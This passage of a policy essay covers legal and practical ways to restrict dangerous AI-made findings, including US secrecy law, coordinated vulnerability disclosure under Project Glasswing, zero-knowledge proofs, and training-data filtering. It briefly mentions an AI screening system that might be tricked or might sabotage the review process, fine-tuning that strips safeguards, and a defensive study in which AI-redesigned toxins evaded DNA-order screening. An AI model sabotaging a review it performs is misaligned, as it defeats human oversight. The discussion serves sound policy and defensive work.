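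The Act does little to restrict AI-made findings because it applies only to people who seek a patent, and someone who discovers an attack on an encryption method has little reason to seek one. Nestor also points out that inventors may publish before they file and still get a patent, and that a 2013 reform widened this exception. A secrecy order issued after publication can't make the invention secret again.

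### Classification, export licences and basic research

Under a 2009 executive order, ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. This includes a contractor's work for the government, but not a discovery a company makes with its own money.

In the early 1980s, American officials tried to restrict some unclassified papers and conferences because they worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open science. President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, issued in September 1985, set a clearer rule. Under it, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Otherwise it may not restrict federally funded fundamental research, including research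 at universities, except where a statute provides for it.

This forces officials to choose between secret and open, rather than create vague categories in between. But classification works poorly at universities. By the time anyone realises that a result should be classified, a dozen students may know it, and some may be foreign citizens who can't get a clearance.

Export controls apply to private companies. Under American rules, emailing technical knowledge abroad counts as exporting it, and so does explaining it to a foreign colleague in the United States. If the knowledge is on a control list, the transfer may need a licence. Published information is exempt, and so is fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions.

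This exemption can make withholding a dual-use finding legally harder than publishing it, even though publishing is more dangerous. A group that plans to publish everything can discuss its result with foreigners freely. If it decides to withhold the result, it may lose the exemption and could then need a licence to warn a foreign manufacturer.

The Dutch government applied European export rules to Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscript in 2012. Sending the paper to *Science* in Washington counted as exporting knowledge about a controlled pathogen, so officials demanded a licence. Fouchier's employer applied under protest and received one within days. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed that the exemption for basic research didn't apply, because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether the exemption applied. In principle,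 export rules can stop a manuscript before a foreign editor sees it, but *Science*'s reviewers had read an earlier version of this one months before.

### Federal rules on risky biology

The US government regulates dangerous biological research mainly through conditions on its funding. Until recently, these rules applied to a short list of agents and experiments. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that lengthened the list, covered experiments that might create pandemic pathogens, and required universities as well as funding agencies to review such work. The policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational research and AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

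That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding in countries of concern, such as China, for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. Elsewhere, it paused that funding until the new policy was ready. Grant recipients who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

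The replacement, the outcome-based policy described at the start, came in July 2026, about ten months late. It partly addresses a complaint Sharma and colleagues made in May that a list of known agents can't cover the new proteins and genetic sequences AI systems produce. But it still doesn't restrict most purely computational research, and a company that trains a biological AI model with its own money has no federal grant to lose. Most other countries have no formal oversight of this kind, and Sharma and colleagues count fewer than 25 that do.

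Suppose that a private company's AI finds a serious attack on an encryption method. The American instruments would apply like this:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone | The information fits the definition | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants and people who know of the invention | An agency head objects to publication | Only if the company seeks a patent |
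| Ordinary classification | People with access to government information | An official's decision | Only if the government owns or controls the finding |
| Export controls | Anyone who transfers listed technology to foreigners | The transfer | Possibly, until the company publishes |
| Biology policy of 2026 | Recipients of federal research money | The expected result of the research | No |

So when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods in December 2026, none of these laws plainly required them to.

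### Two court cases on prior restraint

A new law could fill the gap, but American courts are hostile to prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people to justify blocking it.

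In 1979 a court applied this standard to an article on the hydrogen bomb that *The Progressive* planned to publish. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and government employees and gathered publicly available material. The government conceded that much of the science was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In March a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, barred publication. Warren reasoned that wrongly barring the article would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

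The court's ban lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it. The ban failed to keep the information secret because other people could do what Morland had done.

In the 1990s, US export rules treated encryption software as a munition. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he would need a licence to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel found that the scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions, and provided no adequate court review.

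This ruling didn't last either. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Neither ruling is binding today, so a court that had to rule on an AI finding would have little precedent to follow.

### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher (2025) consider classification a sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Even so, they conclude that enforcing such a scheme would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, but the harm from a paper on training AI models is a forecast, and no court has accepted a forecast as enough to meet that test.

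The government would have some good legal arguments for such restrictions. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups even peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this ruling would support limits on releasing AI models more than it would support secrecy for research, because a ban on publishing has to meet a stricter test.

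They also distinguish between the parts of an AI system. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other, but probably doesn't cover a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads. Critics reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so it's hard to regulate what the model does without regulating expression. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of this.

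A court might uphold a licensing system where it would strike down a flat ban on publication. The system would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The judges in Bernstein's case found roughly these features missing.

Classifying AI research would also be slow. No existing statute lets an agency do it, so Congress would have to pass one. The agency would then normally need up to 90 days for a White House review of its draft rules, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more days for a final review. These steps could take eight months, not counting drafting time. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in cyber capabilities in less time than that. Congress can waive most of these steps, and Mark and Scher urge it to do so.

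The constitutional test seems better suited to single findings than to a whole field. A working attack on a code that banks use today comes much closer to direct and immediate damage than a cleverer way to train models. The government would therefore have its strongest case when the AI's result is specific and demonstrable. Even then it might hesitate to prosecute, because a trial can reveal more than the original leak.

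Nestor argues that patent secrecy orders may also be unconstitutional, but that inventors bound by them struggle to get a free-speech claim before a judge. That difficulty helps explain how such a constitutionally doubtful law has lasted for 75 years.

### When an AI system derives a nuclear secret

The born-secret rule can have odd consequences when an AI system is the author. For example, a customer of a small AI company could ask its research agent a question about nuclear physics. The agent could combine information from published papers alone and correctly describe a weapon feature that the government has never released, even though nobody at the company has a security clearance or a government contract.

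Under the statute, the agent's answer is probably Restricted Data. Using public sources didn't protect Morland or John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified Phillips's work. The department's rules prevent its classification director from newly restricting information in a declassified subject area if it is already widespread in the open literature. But this rule covers the published pieces, and the agent's answer is a new combination of them.

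The AI isn't a legal person, so it can't hold a secret or commit a crime. The customer now has the secret on a screen, and the company has it in its logs. A cloud provider may also have it in a backup, and quite possibly none of them knows that they hold a secret.

Working something out isn't clearly an offence, since the main crime is communicating it with the wrong intent or with reason to believe that it will cause harm. A customer who tells no one the answer has probably done nothing punishable, while one who posts it online might have. The company's position is harder to judge because its product communicated the information. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold the company liable. They note that Judge Warren more or less inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the material, and that AI companies have themselves warned that their models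 might help with such weapons.

That seems too confident for a criminal case. Warren was only deciding whether to block an article, and its publisher had read it. A company that didn't know what its agent had written had little reason to believe that someone would misuse it, and a general warning about future models doesn't change that. A court order to block such answers is much more likely than a conviction. But once officials tell the company what has happened, it can no longer claim it didn't know.

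Whether the model itself is restricted depends partly on how people access it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an open-weight model contains nuclear secrets that users can retrieve, the weights, or at least the relevant part of them, may be born secret. If a company keeps the model on its own computers and filters the outputs, perhaps only the outputs are born secret.

But the weights of the agent in this example contain the ability to work out a secret, not a secret it absorbed. Treating that ability as Restricted Data would be a bit like classifying a physicist's ability to do the same. Zhang and Henderson leave open whether the law would treat it that way. For an open-weight model, the distinction makes little practical difference, because anyone who downloads the model can ask it the same question again. A court could delay the release but couldn't undo it once people had downloaded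 the weights.

A company can't easily test for government secrets, because it would need to know them to recognise them. The government can help with this. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reports that the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson worry that such private channels suit a handful of large companies and leave smaller ones to guess what is secret. They also ask whether governments should concentrate on the steps that come after obtaining information. For nuclear weapons they surely should, because the main obstacle is fissile material.

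### Reviewing 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, it withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. No law required OpenAI to show the papers to the government before posting them, but a law could have done so on the grounds that a few of them might help somebody break a code.

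The patent office already screens on a much larger scale. It receives about 600,000 applications a year, and IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a former commissioner as saying that secrecy work involves "only a few dozen" employees. If 36 employees screened all the applications by hand, each would have to review about 72 per working day, or one every seven minutes. That is enough time to compare a title and summary with a list of subjects, but not to notice that an abstract theorem undermines an encryption method.

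If a specialist spent a full day on each of OpenAI's manuscripts, the same 36 people would finish in four weeks. That delay would be tolerable for one batch, but the NSA's voluntary scheme had handled only about 46 papers by 1982. Some papers would take far longer than a day. Two researchers needed nearly a month to check the AES attack, so ten results of that difficulty would take nearly 20 months of one person's work.

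About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. Such a proof can spare a reviewer from working out whether a theorem is true, but the reviewer must still judge whether the theorem is dangerous.

AI could do the first round of screening. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists AI-assisted code review among the ways to police a treaty limiting AI research, and warns that people may trick the reviewing system or that it may sabotage the process. Suppose two of the 722 papers are dangerous, and a screening model catches 90% of dangerous papers but also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag about 38 papers, nearly all of them harmless, and the 36 specialists could read those in little more than a day instead of four weeks. But if the model's errors are independent,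 it would have a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous papers.

Those error rates are guesses, and the inconsistent scores in the bioRxiv study suggest that the real rates could be higher. The best screening models would also belong to the companies whose work the government wants to check. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies build enough expertise to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on such companies.

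More staff wouldn't help under the nuclear rules, since only two officials can restrict privately generated information. Under other rules, the government would have to decide what happens to papers caught in a backlog. Making authors wait until a review is finished, however long it takes, would give the system one of the defects that the judges criticised in Bernstein's case. If authors could instead publish once a deadline passed, a company could submit several hundred papers at once and be fairly sure that nobody would read them all in time.

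## Disclosure to selected recipients

Someone who finds a flaw usually knows who could repair it, and can tell only those people at first. A government that reviews every manuscript, by contrast, has to guess which ones are dangerous. Software engineers have used selective disclosure for decades, and researchers in cryptography and biology have begun to try versions of it.

### From private report to publication

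In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw checks that it is real, then privately sends the software's maker a description, instructions for reproducing it and, ideally, a suggested repair. The two sides also need a deadline, after which the finder will publish even if the maker has done nothing. The maker then releases a patch. Once users have had time to install it, the finder publishes the details so that other engineers can learn from them and look for similar flaws.

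Without a deadline, a software maker has little reason to hurry, because users can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. But a deadline only works if the finder sometimes enforces it. Tech Brew describes a 2015 dispute in which Google kept to its 90-day deadline and published a flaw in Microsoft's software over Microsoft's objections.

In practice the rules need many exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies the shorter deadlines mentioned earlier, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, to flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. A maker close to a fix can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. If the maker doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and still publish on time. Anthropic generally waits 30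 days after a patch comes out before giving full technical details. This delay mostly slows attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch.

All of this assumes that finding flaws is the slow step, so a maker gets a few reports at a time and has someone to deal with them.

### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the Firefox and HAWK results, and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to let companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft use the model to search their own software for flaws (Anthropic, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Glasswing therefore restricted access to the model as well as to its findings.

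At the launch, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that the model had found, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. That figure sounds worse than it was, because the search had been running for only a few weeks and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws. The later figures are more informative. They cover open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the numbers for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

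| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 a week over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check, so they may include false alarms.

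Another backlog forms before the reports go out. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers through this route. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says it knows of many real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. A finder in that position is unintentionally withholding findings from the people who could fix the flaws.

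Other people find some of these flaws in the meantime. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. In another case, VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, found that the firm AISLE had supplied a fix for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. These cases were harmless, but an attacker who found the same flaw wouldn't supply a patch.

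The shortage is mostly of people. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks and says that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using a publicly available Anthropic model to fix their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid engineers and didn't need to negotiate with anyone. Anthropic has since announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026) and a free scanning service that maintainers can choose to join.

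Critics think the flaws are less impressive than advertised. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records, and reports that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. By May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, so the open-source figures may miss most of the benefit.

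Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in April that open models and Chinese companies could match the model's cyber skills in six to twelve months, according to The CyberWire. That would be between October 2026 and April 2027. A restriction of that length gave a company like Mozilla a real head start but was far too short for the volunteers.

### Fingerprints of secret findings

While the details stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the finder is exaggerating. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls Anthropic's refusal to release them "a big problem". A cryptographic commitment solves a small part of this problem. The finder publishes a short fingerprint of a document now and the document itself later, and anyone can then check that the two match.

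Suppose someone finds a flaw on line 4,217 of a 10,000-line program. To make a simple fingerprint, the finder squares the line number, which gives 17,783,089, and publishes the last four digits, 3089. After the maker patches the flaw, the finder reveals the line number, and anyone can confirm that its square ends in 3089.

This toy version fails in two ways. A finder who had been wrong about line 4,217 could claim to have meant line 5,783, because its square, 33,443,089, ends in the same four digits. And an attacker could try all 10,000 lines, see that only eight give 3089, and easily find the flaw among them.

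Anthropic uses SHA-3, a standard function that turns a document of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint, or to recover a document from its fingerprint. An attacker can still guess the contents and check the guess against the fingerprint. If the document contained only a line number, a computer could try all 10,000 possibilities in a moment. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the document. Anthropic's documents instead contain a full description of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In practice, nobody could guess all of that word for word.

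Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 such fingerprints in November. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows only the fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the estimated severity after reporting the flaw. Once the deadline has passed, it names the software and publishes the document so that readers can check it against the fingerprint.

A fingerprint proves very little until the finder reveals the document behind it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind theirs could be empty. Even a matching document shows only that the finder had already written it when the fingerprint appeared. The flaw might be trivial or imaginary, and somebody else might have found it earlier. Anthropic takes its dates from its own records and says that they can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint, so outsiders can rely only on the day the fingerprint became public.

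A dishonest finder could also commit to a thousand guesses and later reveal only the ten that proved right. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a fingerprint, so readers can count the failures. VulnCheck found 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the document stays secret, so outsiders can't see what was wrong with the finding.

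### Proving that a result exists

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a public program adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The proof shows that somebody ran this program and got 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Each step of a program follows from the previous one by fixed rules, so software can turn those rules into equations and prove that some secret input satisfies them all.

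Google used such a proof in March 2026. Its researchers had found a way for a quantum computer to do the main calculation in an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things, with far fewer resources. No existing quantum computer is large enough to run the attack. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, wanted to publish it as usual, but others objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish a proof that the design existed (Gidney 2026, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*).

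Babbush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that resource estimates without supporting data can look unscientific, especially to sceptical cryptocurrency users. They therefore backed their estimates with a public program that ran the secret design on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the resources used. A design that gave a wrong answer for one input in a thousand would have had about one chance in 8,000 of passing. Defenders could learn roughly how large a quantum computer the attack would need, and plan when to replace their encryption, without seeing the design.

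In April the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's program for checking the proof and used them to forge a proof of an even better attack that didn't exist. Google fixed the program, and its own result was sound. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the program, which is a good argument for keeping the checking process open even when the finding is secret.

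On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a design that matched Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave the full method, ending the secrecy after two months. Gidney wasn't surprised, because an earlier paper from the same group at Google had already explained the main technique. Gidney thinks that the proof attracted people to the problem and showed them that it had a solution. It also let criminals know whom to threaten for the answer. An open contest to improve on the design followed, and by September Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, had reported a design that needs fewer resources than Google's, though they caution that the figures aren't strictly comparable.

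Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." That seems right for this finding, because two months of secrecy achieve nothing when nobody has the machine to run the attack. If an attack worked on ordinary computers, two months might be enough to patch some of the systems it threatened. A proof can persuade a bank to start an expensive replacement, but it would be a poor way to organise the patching, because an engineer repairing a particular flaw needs to know what the flaw is.

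### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

The best-developed example in biology concerns the screening of DNA orders, described earlier. Microsoft researchers tested whether AI could disguise a dangerous protein well enough to pass the screening. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

Researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, and produced more than 70,000 variants. When they tested four screening programs on the DNA that encodes these variants, the programs missed many. The researchers treated this like a software flaw. They told screening companies and DNA makers privately, helped to develop patches and published afterwards. With the patches, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

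That is a large improvement, but the remaining 3% could matter to somebody who can try many variants. The test also ran entirely on computers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA maker that took part, told the National Academies workshop that nobody could make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would be "excellent weapons". The 97% figure therefore depends on a prediction of which variants would work.

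The published paper describes the problem and the results, but leaves out the more hazardous data and code. A separate non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds them. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. IBBIS grades the material by hazard, from summaries up to working software, and a request for the software needs a much stronger justification. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS may release material once the danger has passed, and the arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

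Deciding what to leave out was difficult. Diggans said reviewers' opinions ranged widely and depended on how much risk each would tolerate. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because information was removed from the paper until everyone was satisfied. This is the veto problem described earlier, in which one mistaken objection can block a useful disclosure. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

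Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, said that its outside reviewers agreed fairly readily about a model release, perhaps because the company had asked them to consider concrete, immediate risks and ignore imagined ones. Narrower instructions probably make agreement easier, but they may also lead to worse decisions if nobody can yet concretely describe the risk that matters.

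### Gatekeepers, replication and leaks

Whoever chooses the recipients gains power over everyone else. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* objects that Project Glasswing let one company find flaws, coordinate their disclosure and control access to the tool. The project's partners could protect themselves months before their competitors. At first they also worked under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic says the partners had asked for these agreements, and it loosened them in May. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had complained privately about the programme, which left most of them out.

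Some recipients may want to use a flaw instead of repairing it. The CyberWire cites a report that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes, was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses they found to the US government, which has an interest in both repairing and exploiting them. IBBIS is a better model in this respect, because it neither made the discovery nor sells a product based on it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing, but that body would need funding. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the workshop that academics and small companies can't afford to run tiered access, and that governments would need to help.

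Restricted access also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders discovered the gap between the AI's severity ratings and the maintainers' only after Anthropic had revealed some of the flaws. In the protein study, a sceptical scientist can apply for the data, but applying takes time, and a committee may trust a famous university more readily than an unknown laboratory abroad. Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. That would help with fairness, but anyone checking a result would still need permission from the people keeping it secret.

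The chance of a leak follows the same formula as the unilateralist's curse. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a finding in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. Those recipient counts are close to Glasswing's size before and after it added about 150 organisations (Plushcap, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). The 1% is invented, and Glasswing's partners don't all receive every finding. Knowledge of a flaw in one company's product may never leave that company, so the number of people who know about each flaw can stay small even when many have the tool.

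The organization that makes a finding can also leak information. Digital Watch reports that in March an error in Anthropic's publishing system made nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Mythos Preview. Some findings also can't be kept within a small group. A weakness in a common encryption method affects banks, governments, phone makers and millions of other users, and they can't all replace the method without learning that something is wrong.

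## Limits on what AI systems learn and will help with

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the fingers go white and numb. Some papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood. King recounts that no publication had connected the two findings. An editor who wanted to keep the idea secret wouldn't have found it in any single manuscript.

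Swanson had to find and read those papers, whereas a language model has already learned from much of the literature. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that oversight of biology has always depended on what institutions could see, such as a funding proposal, a manuscript or an order for DNA. A dangerous capability may now lie in a model's parameters, or in the way an agent combines ordinary steps, and other laboratories may be using it before any reviewer sees it. Developers have therefore begun to limit what AI systems learn and what they will help with.

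### How developers filter training data

A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step way to filter them that uses little computing power. First, a program searched every document for terms typical of papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contained few or none of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged whether each remaining document covered the sensitive topics or only ordinary biology. This second step used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

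The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full data and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the second step and deleted everything the word search had caught, more than 8% of all documents. To test what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used multiple-choice questions that are harmless but serve as a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapon maker. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard version of this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version in which a model can't compare the options.

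On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of tampering, where a step is one small adjustment to the parameters. The filtered models' ignorance withstood 10,000 steps, although O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't many in absolute terms.

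The models were small and weak, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the standard questions. Nobody knows whether the result would hold for a model hundreds of times larger, which might work out some of the deleted material from the remaining biology. The test also measures factual knowledge, not tacit knowledge.

A model trained on filtered data can still use the excluded information when it is supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well. Data exclusion therefore offers little protection for a finding that is already easy to look up, though a person could look it up without a model too. This weakness could be useful to companies that run their own models. A company could train one filtered model for everybody and let only trusted users connect it to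 a library of sensitive papers.

The researchers released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, because a ready-made collection would have risked drawing attention to dangerous information.

### Evo 2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two released models show how much the effect of excluding training data depends on the subject. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the genome model Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Its developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. ScienceBlog reports that the model then did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random".

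*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed viral proteins from its training data and that its performance on viruses dropped. However, other people can partly restore an excluded ability after a model is released.

Evo 2's developers could decide fairly easily what to leave out, because databases normally record which virus a genome comes from and what that virus infects. But the exclusion was also very broad. The group investigating the failing cattle vaccine would get little help from Evo 2, because the excluded viruses include those that infect cattle.

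Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with hacking. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) places in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

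The new model fails the test 19% of the time, twice the 9.5% it would have without the exclusion. Its score still rose 48 points over the previous model's, compared with the 57.5 points it would have gained without the exclusion. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the rest is available to anyone who downloads the model.

The tests aren't comparable, but the exclusion plainly removed far more of the targeted ability from Evo 2 than from Kimi. O'Brien and colleagues offer a likely reason. They think filtering works well for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, and badly for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking is somewhere in between, because some of it is specialist knowledge but much of it is skill at reading code and noticing mistakes, which a model also needs for ordinary programming. Moonshot could hardly remove that skill, since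 it promotes Kimi as a rival to the best American models at coding.

### Security levels for biological data

Developers who want to exclude dangerous data currently have to guess what counts. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University complains that there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data pose a meaningful risk. The data also stay online for others to use, whatever one developer decides. More than 100 researchers have endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, as Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) note in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Pannu, Bloomfield and others have turned the general idea into a scheme of five Biosecurity Data Levels:

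| Level | What it covers | Main conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new species or escape detection | Proof of identity, a hardware key, and hidden marks that make copies traceable |
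| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work only inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance, and closer monitoring inside the secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and get back only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying health records in England, already works this way. If researchers trained a model on the most hazardous data in such an environment, they couldn't take its parameters out, so nobody could release it as an open-weight model.

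Pannu's scheme would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. That 1% could include a large share of the data a virologist works with. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

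The scheme would cover only newly created data, so it would do little about the many viral sequences that are already public. Its higher levels also rest on the assumption that a model can't learn enough from sequences alone and needs measurements of what a virus does, such as how well it binds to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do, and say the levels will need revising if larger models get good at this.

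The levels also apply to datasets, but language models learn much of their information from ordinary prose. One paper Sharma and colleagues flagged in their search of bioRxiv was about how bat coronaviruses spread to other species. It had a legitimate public health purpose, and the details that raised its score were in the title and abstract. A language model could summarise such details for a reader with little training, and a rule about datasets wouldn't prevent that.

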